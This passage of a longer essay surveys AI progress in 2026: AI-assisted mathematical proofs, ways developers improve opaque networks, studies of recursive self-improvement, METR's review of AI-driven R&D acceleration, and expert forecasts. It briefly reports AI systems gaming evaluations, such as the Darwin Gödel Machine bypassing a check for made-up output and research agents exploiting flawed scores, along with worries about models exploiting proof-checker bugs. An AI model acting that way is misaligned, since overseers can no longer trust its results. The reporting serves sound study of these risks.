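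In August 2026 Claude could not prove the Riemann hypothesis, though it made progress on a related problem, as Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. Under the hypothesis, all the important zeros of a certain function, which encode the primes, lie on one line, at 1/2. Mathematicians had known only that these zeros lie between 0 and 1. By October an AI had proved a weaker version of the hypothesis, which narrowed the range to between 1/8 and 7/8. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) notes that human experts had unpacked this proof, unlike other recent ones.

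On 20 November the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account. The timeline covers the 41 days from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

Alpöge chose the direction. He had a way to combine two ideas in a simplified problem, and he guided Claude to the matching situation in the real one. The argument derives from a method that the mathematician Stepanov used to prove a counterpart of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. Stepanov's method relies on polynomials that have the same root many times, as (x − 2)^5 has the root 2 five times. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repetition.

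The decisive step was to imitate the repetition with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that each turn one highly symmetric function into another. The chain's length grows with the square root of the range, so a sum over the first million numbers needs about a thousand lifts. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, notes that Alpöge credits the idea of using this chain to Claude. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

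Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, a proof-checking language. That is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). A draft in ordinary prose ran past 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish it. Reading it at 300 pages a day would take more than two years. One independently written checker checked the whole Lean proof in under 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

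A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got identical results.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

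Using several proof checkers guards against a bug in any one of them. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and some people worried that an AI might exploit one instead of doing the proof. He has not seen an AI try this without being asked to. His own checker has a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, and it accepted Alpöge's proof.

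A human mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, may also have been getting close to a proof. He had shared a 940-page draft of a different proof with other mathematicians months earlier. He wrote it without AI, but he says it is far from ready.

### Computer science and cryptography

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about n^3 operations with the method taught in schools. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and later researchers lowered the exponent to about 2.37. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 2.25. When n is 10,000, n^3 is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion, but the exponent leaves out constant factors that can make a method useless at practical sizes.

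Seven weeks later OpenAI proved that no method can have a lower exponent. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was more shocked by this result. He had thought that proving the exponent exceeds 2 would not be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Many of his colleagues had been extremely confident that the exponent was 2, so the AI settled a question that many experts had gotten wrong.

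Shpilka (2026) worked through the October method and wrote it up for other researchers in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild of OpenAI's Lean code for the later proof that the exponent can go no lower. The rebuild passed two automated checkers.

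The October release contained hundreds of other results. Aaronson counts 372 in his post *The Mathocalypse* (2026), while Williams counts 706. Aaronson follows the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture most closely. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. It concerns long lists of equations that each fix the difference between two unknowns. It states that even when some choice of values would satisfy 99 percent of the equations, finding values that satisfy just 1 percent is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

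In late October an OpenAI model also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3SAT, a standard NP-complete logic puzzle, grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. The new method's time grows roughly as e^(n/√(log n)). For a million variables, √(log n) is only about 4, so the method is still far too slow for large puzzles.

Aaronson also had a conjecture of his own at stake, which he and Andris Ambainis proposed in 2009. It states that if the output of a low-degree polynomial in many yes-or-no variables varies appreciably, at least one variable must have a noticeable influence on it. A quantum algorithm that reads its input T times corresponds to a polynomial of degree at most 2T. If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer could soon predict the algorithm's answer on most inputs by repeatedly reading the most influential variable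 and simplifying the polynomial.

A team led by David Turturean and Jim Halverson at the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture with its own research software and an unreleased Claude model. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the system found the proof on the third day of a run. In a November post collected in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026), Aaronson writes that the proof can be trusted because it has a Lean certificate and human experts have read and understood it.

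HAWK was a proposed US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and experts had examined it for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one researcher and the model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength, so a key that would have taken 2^128 steps to break would now take 2^64. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the work.

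### New ideas or more work

Some of the year's achievements needed no new theorem. In September Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. Dozens of agents directed by one researcher wrote it in 11 days. Turning known arguments into steps small enough for the proof checker Lean to verify took a huge amount of skilled work, but people had already supplied the central ideas.

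The Unique Games proof is the clearest case of a new idea, because specialists have analyzed it in detail. Proofs of this kind encode a candidate solution with so much redundancy that a few spot checks reveal most errors. Earlier attempts used two known codes, and Moshkovitz can identify the obstacle that stopped each one. The AI invented another code that avoids both obstacles. She called it "some alien craziness" on first reading. A few weeks later, after studying it with colleagues including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture, she could describe it as a known code with an added noise test.

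According to Aaronson, the matrix method also took a completely different approach from earlier methods. The Aaronson–Ambainis proof is weaker evidence that AI can go beyond people, since Aaronson thinks people would very likely have found a proof given more years. The attack on HAWK, which experts had missed, is hard to classify because it could have come from insight or from patience.

The Riemann proof seems to combine a new idea with an enormous quantity of work. In March 2026, Williams reports, the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize the problem partly because they expect a proof to need either a new type of mathematics or a new link between distant areas. The chain of theta lifts may be such a link. But the proof's originality is much less well established than its correctness, because the main testimony about the chain's importance comes from Alpöge, an Anthropic employee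 who admits that he has not mastered large parts of the argument.

Several of the results also drew on people's ideas. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that hours before the announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about his own progress with Alpöge, which built on a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

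None of these results tests Zahavy's claim that language models cannot invent the premises of a new physical theory. Mathematicians had already stated the problems and the axioms, and checking a proposed proof required no experiment.

### Where models still fall short

The models explain their discoveries badly. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper "impossible to read" without AI help, with irrelevant citations and claims scattered throughout. Alpöge's 17-million-line proof contains no comments, and Maier writes that nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain it from end to end. By contrast, four researchers at MIT and Stanford had a clear exposition of the Aaronson–Ambainis proof ready by the time Aaronson wrote about it.

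De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a real proof has to give people insight. Their definition doesn't affect whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but explaining is part of what the best mathematicians do, and on this evidence the models do it worse. This may be partly because of how the models write, rather than what they can work out. When Moshkovitz asked GPT-6 Astra for the central claims about one component, it gathered them from all over the paper.

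The models also make mistakes when nothing checks their work. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson noted that people had retracted several AI results that lacked a Lean certificate, but none yet that had one. Mathematicians publish errors too, but a model can produce hundreds of papers at once, far more than colleagues can read.

A model can also be badly wrong about its own abilities. In an exchange reproduced by Mowshowitz, Claude put the chance that an effort like Alpöge's would succeed within 40 days at 0.05 percent and called any estimate above 0.5 percent "badly miscalibrated". Part of its mistake was not considering that someone might be asking because the proof already existed.

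Errors matter more in long projects, because a model that gets each of 100 steps right 97 percent of the time rarely finishes without a mistake. If a checker catches every mistake and allows three attempts at each step, the same model will finish more than 99 percent of such projects. Lean is such a checker, so 17 million correct lines of Lean are weak evidence that a model could organise a conference, where a mistake such as booking the wrong hall may go unnoticed until the guests arrive. Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

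The models' results are less one-sided in direct contests with specialists outside mathematics. Claude Opus 5's average in Anthropic's RNA test did not beat the best participant, and professional forecasters were still ahead of AI systems in May 2026.

AI+ concerns the mind, so a machine could qualify without a plumber's manual skill. It would still need a plumber's ability to diagnose a fault behind a wall from a sound and a damp patch, and a proof in Lean is no evidence of that ability.

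### How close this comes to AI+

The best models now seem to outperform any single mathematician at proving theorems that people have already stated. No person has ever solved as many long-standing problems in as many fields within two months as these models have. More than one company has models with this ability. Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November and OpenAI released its own later that day, as Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

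Laboratories publish their successes more readily than their failures, so an impressive list might contain only problems that suit machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the Riemann hypothesis resolves this worry, because for decades people had named it in advance as the warning sign of very advanced AI. This is a good point, but it shows only that AI can solve famous problems, not that it will solve any given one. P versus NP was still open when Aaronson wrote on 25 November, though he felt that a proof was not far off.

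It is harder to say how much the AI contributed. AI+ has to be more intelligent than the best person, and a result from a number theorist working with Claude doesn't show that Claude alone meets that standard. Alpöge picked the approach, and people had posed every problem described here. The mathematicians' part might turn out to be small, but a fair test would have to give a model and a leading mathematician the same field and compare how fruitful their chosen questions were.

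Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can test definitively, including building better AI. Williams thinks the ability may not spread far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and programming. The evidence so far fits both views, because the areas where general-purpose models have clearly passed the best people are ones where answers can be checked easily and reliably. Humanity's Last Exam covers subjects far beyond those areas, but its answers can also be checked against a key.

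Chalmers's argument can be applied to one ability at a time, and it now looks right for theorem-proving, because the methods that brought models to the level of a good student later took them past the professors. AI+ in his full sense would also have to surpass the best people at tasks where quality is harder to check, such as judging which of two legal strategies is wiser or teaching a struggling child to read.

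## Improving trained networks that nobody fully understands

Developers have several ways to make a better model, and few of them require knowing what goes on inside the last one.

### Changing the training

Developers can train a larger network without understanding how the smaller one works. They choose how many layers and units it will have, fill its connections with random numbers and run the training program again. OpenAI's large GPT-4.5 scored 10 points above GPT-4o on Anthropic's capability scale.

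Training an existing network further doesn't require such knowledge either, because an algorithm calculates how to adjust each parameter. OpenAI did this in 2022 with InstructGPT, which learned from worked examples and from people's ratings of its answers. Jawwadh (2026) notes in *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The test measured which answers people liked, so it doesn't show that the smaller model knew more.

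Finding better algorithms and data requires understanding training in general, but not any particular network. Researchers can test whether a new update rule helps by training small networks. By Patel and Han's measurements, improvements in training text and methods between 2019 and 2025 together had the same effect as using about 44 times as much compute, at least for small networks.

### Leaving the parameters alone

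A system can also improve while its parameters stay the same. With search at run time, AlphaGo Zero was rated more than 2,000 points higher than its network alone. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, cites a study by Snell and colleagues in which using compute for search and revision at run time could help more than using it for a larger model. The survey also cites evidence that language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make their answers worse.

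Better tools, instructions and memory help too. Engineers call the code that supplies them the *harness*, and people can read and edit it like any other program. 虎嗅's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field, reports that a method called ELITE raised the score on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, from 60.0 to 85.6 percent, removing almost two thirds of the failures without changing the underlying model.

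Developers can also run many copies of a model at once. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an April 2026 experiment in which parallel Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. In about a week, two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the performance gap between the weak teacher and a student trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. If the two people each worked 40 hours, the agents worked ten times as long in total. Anthropic adds that the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, and that people chose the problem and the scoring.

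### Changing the parameters directly

The K2 Team merged five specialised versions of its network in a few minutes without knowing what any single number in them did. Merging is easier because such versions start from the same network, so a given connection usually still does a similar job in each.

Developers can also enlarge a trained network without understanding it. Suppose a unit passes on its signal through a connection of strength 0.6. A developer can add a second unit with the same incoming connections and give each of the two an outgoing strength of 0.3. Together they pass on the same signal as the original unit did, so the network's output doesn't change. Further training can then give the two units different functions.

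A model might be able to improve itself by editing its own parameters. 虎嗅 describes an experiment called Self-Rewriting, in which a model with 27 billion parameters did this and improved for eight rounds in a row, gaining 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen. It also repaired a damaged copy of itself, raising the copy's score on an image test from 7 to 70 percent. Smaller models gained nothing or damaged themselves.

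Only editing through *interpretability*, the study of what the parts of a network do, requires understanding how the network works inside. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes work by Ferrando and colleagues, who found patterns of activity in a model that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. The researchers changed how often the model made things up by altering those patterns. This required understanding only one small part of the network, but the large gains so far have come from the other methods.

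Opacity still has a cost. Developers who cannot predict the effect of a change have to try it, and they pay for every trial.

### Whether a system must understand itself

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang argue that opacity becomes a barrier once AI has to improve itself without people. They start from a puzzle that John von Neumann considered in the late 1940s. Machines usually make things simpler than themselves, but living things make offspring as complex as themselves and, over many generations, more complex ones.

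Von Neumann described a machine with a blueprint of itself on a tape. One part copies the tape, a second builds whatever a tape describes, and a third controls the other two. The controller has the tape copied twice, has a new machine built from one copy, and attaches the other copy to the new machine. The new machine can therefore reproduce too, and any useful change to the tape passes to later generations. Von Neumann concluded that machines above a certain threshold of complexity can make machines more complex than themselves, while those below it make only simpler ones.

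Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use simulation instead of building. They describe a program that contains its own code, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, scores the result and outputs a modified version of the code. A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 guarantees that such programs exist. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also prove that any finite, self-contained program able to direct every kind of change to itself must contain a description of its whole working part and a way to read that description. From this they conjecture that only a system built this way can keep improving itself recursively without human help, a requirement they call the *introspection threshold*.

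They think current models have not been shown to reach the threshold. A deployed model has no established way to read and control its own parameters, and there are far too many to fit in its input at once. At one token per parameter, the 375 billion parameters of the largest K2-Horizon model would fill more than 700,000 of the longest passages it trained on. An agent that rewrites its harness but not its model changes only part of itself. What models report about themselves may also be phrases they learned from human text, though the evidence is mixed. One study found that a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict it, while other studies found no such advantage.

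The theorem is about self-contained programs, and extending it to real AI is much less secure. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang acknowledge that their results do not show where today's models stand, and that crossing the threshold would not guarantee better performance. They point out that attempts at self-improvement often stall after a few rounds, but a missing or unreliable verifier would explain that just as well. AlphaGo Zero improved through 29 million games with no model of its own workings. They could reply that the program never improved its own training algorithm, which people wrote.

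A system can improve its training method instead of reading its own parameters. An AI that writes training code for a successor works with readable text, like the K2 Team's published recipe, and this text plays the role of von Neumann's tape. The AI can't tell from the recipe alone what a change will do, but it can test the change on small networks.

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes how, as an ordinary user, he asked an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch. The AI did so after a single prompt, and when he asked for improvements, it tried many, with some success. The new model was far weaker than the AI that made it, which he attributes largely to its small scale. He suggests that a few key algorithmic improvements might be enough for an AI to train a model larger and more capable than itself.

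### How much of the work AI does

When a model improves the training recipe, the result depends on how good the model is at research. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Huxiu (虎嗅) reports that at Google, AI writes more than 75 percent of production code, but only 11.9 percent of proposed code changes went through with little human interaction.

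Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up the same program, which trains a small AI and must still pass fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The 52-fold figure depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, but the comparisons between models and with people are fair.

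The models are weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path, and asked models for a next step without showing them what happened afterwards. Another copy of Claude, which could see the outcome, preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 to the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64 percent of the time. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

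The more important question is whether all this help makes the models improve faster. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that AI had multiplied their output by four. Such polls are weak evidence. Reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised a similar survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge these effects accurately.

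METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises the findings:

- Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace.
- The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.
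- Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.
- METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of it.

If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra speed, Anthropic would still be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. These numbers are hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public.

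Anthropic's policy threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress requires a doubling of pace that AI plausibly caused. The company said in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report.

Some economic models predict that automating AI research could produce many years of progress in months, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. Cotra writes that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

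### Programs that rewrite themselves

*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI improves AI, and the improved system is then better at making further improvements. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber imagined a "Gödel machine" that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are rarely practical, so researchers now test changes instead.

The Darwin Gödel Machine does this with agents that write software. It keeps an archive of agents that have rewritten their own code and scores them on programming tests, on the theory that a better programmer will also be better at rewriting itself. The method depends on these tests, which an agent may learn to cheat. Another 虎嗅 article reports that the Darwin Gödel Machine bypassed a check meant to detect made-up output.

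*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system with two levels. At the upper level, an agent reads the code of an AI research agent and proposes a rewrite. At the lower level, the rewritten agent works on tasks such as training a model to reach a target, with a fixed dollar budget for each task. The system grades the agent's solutions on data the agent has never seen. If the average grade beats the best so far, the rewrite becomes the starting point for the next one. The language models inside the agents stayed the same, so only the code around them could improve.

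Over eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that engineers at the company Weco had developed over two years scored 0.749. One improvement gave the model a short summary of its recent attempts instead of the full history, which made prompts about 50 times shorter on some tests. Another switched strategies when progress stalled.

Some of this could be luck. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) considers a program that tries 99 rewrites, all exactly as good as the original, and keeps each one that scores higher than the best so far. If the scores vary independently by chance, it keeps 4.2 rewrites on average. Two further runs of AIDE² kept two and four, so the number of accepted rewrites is poor evidence of progress. More convincing evidence comes from four benchmarks that played no part in the selection,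 on which the final agent matched or beat the one that people had built.

Srikanth and colleagues found the resulting agent hard to interpret, even though all of its code was readable. They could not tell which components improved its performance and which were leftovers. When they replayed one new rule for choosing among solutions, they found that it had never changed any choice. Ordinary programs can therefore be hard to understand when a search process writes them, but this did not stop the search from finding better ones.

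### Better products and better improvers

AIDE² produced a better research agent, but that agent may not be better at improving agents, and testing this is easy to get wrong. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an example with two systems, one that any improver can raise by 0.1 points and another that any improver can raise by 0.8. If an early improver works on the first system and a later one on the second, the later improver looks eight times better even though the improvers are equally good. A fair test gives both improvers the same starting system and budget.

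Srikanth and colleagues ran a test of this kind, which they call the ignition test. They had a self-improved agent, taken from the middle of the AIDE² run, and the human-built agent each improve the same starting agent in three runs of 50 steps each. The self-improved agent's runs ended with an average grade of 0.780, and the human-built agent's with 0.782. The self-improved agent got close to its final grade in about half as many steps, but the team called the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs.

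Chen, Zhu and Zheng looked for such tests across the field. They searched for studies of recursive self-improvement posted up to 17 October 2026 and found 114 that had built and tested a system, 90 of which described their own system as recursively self-improving. Of those 90, 26 claimed a better improver. Most of the 26 offered some comparison in support, but only four compared an earlier and a later improver from the same start at equal cost:

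| What the studies did | Number |
|---|---|
| Claimed a better improver | 26 |
| Reported any related comparison | 23 |
| Reported that the comparison favoured their method | 22 |
| Compared old and new from the same start at equal cost | 4 |

Three of the four found that the later improver did better, and the fourth had mixed results. In one of them, the original improver added 4.9 points to a system and the updated one added 7.2 points to an identical copy. This is evidence that the improver itself got better, but it covers a single step. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a different survey with the same main title, similarly concludes that systems can improve how they produce updates in limited settings, and that studies have not established reliably accelerating improvement.

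The audit covers only papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or something close to it, so it misses unpublished work inside companies. A language model did the first round of coding and made many mistakes in the sample that people checked, but the counts of improver comparisons come from an independent coding.

The gap in the evidence matters more for Chalmers's amplification premise than for the extension premise, which does not require AI to improve itself. Evidence about products is stronger, though far from complete. By the audit's count, 60 percent of the 90 studies tested their final system on tasks not used to select it, but the figure was 45 percent in the sample that people checked.

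### Compute and experiments

The gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the share of total time that part takes, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If writing code takes half of a research team's time and AI makes it eight times faster, the whole job gets done only about 1.8 times faster. Even if writing the code took no time, the job would get done only twice as fast. Anthropic already has this problem, since people now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it.

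Checking whether a change helps often costs more than coming up with it. 虎嗅 cites a study in which checking took 74.8 to 93.6 percent of the total cost of self-improvement loops. If so, an improver that came up with changes at no cost would reduce the total by about a quarter at most, and by as little as about 6 percent. Srikanth and colleagues could not get a conclusive result from their ignition test because more runs would have been too expensive.

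Improvements to trained networks are especially expensive to test at full size. An improvement that works on small networks may shrink or vanish at larger scale, as it did when Anthropic tried its agents' result on full-size models. So a laboratory that wants to be sure has to pay for a large training run. Copies of an AI researcher do not help with this unless they make experiments cheaper or choose better ones.

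Models may become able to choose better experiments if their judgement of what to try next keeps improving. They may also help supply the compute. According to 虎嗅, OpenAI says AI has improved its chip designs by up to about 14 percent on a combined measure of power, performance and area. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Anthropic thinks a shortage of chips or electricity could stall progress, but considers this unlikely.

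A shortage of compute would make the method harder to extend, but not impossible. Chalmers left open whether a lack of resources is a defeater, so if a shortage stalled progress for years, that would not clearly count for or against his premise.

### A successor that nobody can vouch for

An AI that could build a better successor might have reason not to, because the successor could have different goals. If the first AI's goal is to cure diseases and the successor's is something else, a more capable successor would lead to a worse outcome by the first AI's standards. Trained networks are opaque, so the first AI could not read the successor's goals from its parameters any more than people can.

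It cannot get a complete mathematical guarantee either. As Zhang, Yuan and Zhang explain, a consistent formal system cannot prove its own soundness, and for the same reason it cannot fully certify a successor that reasons in the same way. They settle for approximate trust, based on how the successor behaves over a limited period. People rely on similar evidence when they appoint a hospital director, but the director cannot become vastly more capable than they are.

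In Chalmers's terms, an AI that declined for this reason would be a defeater, specifically a case of disinclination. Anthropic says models might be "sufficiently wise to halt development" if they had not solved the problem of aligning their successors' goals. For now, people decide whether to train the next model, and companies that fear falling behind have reasons to continue.

An AI unwilling to train a successor could still improve itself without changing its parameters, by running more copies, reasoning for longer or writing better tools. Those changes seem less likely to alter its goals, but they can still change its behaviour in ways nobody planned. Srikanth and colleagues tested how often their agents exploited a flawed score instead of doing the job properly. The rate fell from 55 to 32 percent as the harness changed, although nothing in the process had selected for a lower rate.

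## What experts expect beyond human level, and how past forecasts fared

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026 on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

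The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median date of 2047. Allowing for the 20 percent chance that AGI does not arrive this century, the experts' forecast implies about a 40 percent chance by 2050 and a 50 percent chance only by about 2057.

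This definition falls between human level and AI+. It doesn't require beating the best lawyer or chemist, but no one person is in the top tenth of every profession. A note to the same post gives a stricter definition, close to AI+, that requires beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. However, the main text presents the first definition as the one in the question panelists answered.

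### Surveys about the next step

The survey that best matches the extension premise is more than a decade old. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom polled 549 people and got 170 replies. They defined human-level AI, much as Chalmers does, as a machine that could carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. The median estimate was an even chance of it arriving around 2040 to 2050 and a 90 percent chance by 2075.

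They then asked how likely it was that, once such machines existed, others would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answer was 10 percent within two years and 75 percent within 30 years. Among the most-cited AI researchers who replied, the medians were 5 and 50 percent. The extension premise allows the improvement to take decades and does not require machines to surpass people *greatly*, so most of these respondents would probably have accepted it. But part of the sample came from attendees of conferences on general AI, who presumably take the idea more seriously than their colleagues do.

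AI Impacts has asked researchers who publish at the main machine learning conferences a similar question. According to Thorstad, the median respondent to its 2016 survey of 352 researchers gave a 10 percent chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI. Over half the respondents thought a weakened argument for an intelligence explosion had more than a 40 percent chance of being right. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median respondent gave a 60 percent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years of human-level AI.

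These surveys start from a much higher level of AI than Müller and Bostrom did. AI Impacts defines "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Such a machine would already be near AI+, so a question about what follows it is closer to Chalmers's amplification premise. Researchers' forecasts of when the machine itself will arrive are more relevant to his extension premise. The 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey put the chance of such a machine at 10 percent by 2027 and 50 percent by 2047.

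Researchers are more sceptical about current methods. In a 2025 survey of 475 people for a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That is compatible with the extension premise, because someone can expect today's methods to stall and others to replace them. The answers also depend on what respondents meant by "current approaches", since in early 2025 some may have meant only larger pretraining runs, while others would have included reinforcement learning.

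For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. The researchers agreed that AI could improve itself recursively but disagreed about when, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth. Company researchers see unreleased models, which may make them better informed, but they also have a stake in their employers' success. The sample also leans towards people who care about the question, since Field and colleagues found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion".

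*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, warns that AI development could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, wrote that the companies were very close to AI that could exceed "even the best people on almost every metric of intelligence". Employees who disagreed had no reason to sign, so the number of signatures does not show how common the view is.

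Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is a view about what should happen rather than a forecast, but if governments or companies acted on it, they could delay or prevent the improvement of AI beyond human level.

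No one in these surveys had seen a machine surpass humans at everything, so their answers are weak evidence about whether a ceiling exists. The surveys are more useful for identifying what informed people disagree about most, which is how fast AI will improve and whether today's methods are enough.

### How wording changes the answers

The 2023 survey also asked about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median date was 2116, 69 years later than for high-level machine intelligence. But an occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could also do every occupation. Consistent respondents would therefore have dated full automation no later than high-level machine intelligence.

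The answers also change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation moved from 2164 to 2116.

Some survey respondents give a probability for each of three years, and others give a year for each of three probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts turn these answers into a single date by fitting a curve to each person's answers and combining the curves, and that both steps take judgement. For example, if three researchers put the chance of some event by 2040 at 10, 20 and 90 percent, the average is 40 percent but the median is 20 percent.

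The 2026 panel's answers are also harder to interpret because panelists predicted what the panel would come to agree on. Its organisers had to correct an earlier report that treated such an answer as a plain probability. The average expert had predicted that 23 percent of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a fast scenario. This does not mean the fast scenario has a 23 percent chance of happening, because someone certain that the panel would split 77 to 23 would give the same answer.

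### Who does not reply

AI Impacts invited around 20,000 researchers to take its 2023 survey, and about 15 percent of those it reached replied. Katja Grace, who has led the survey four times, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that few people could have declined because they disliked questions about catastrophe, since the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end.

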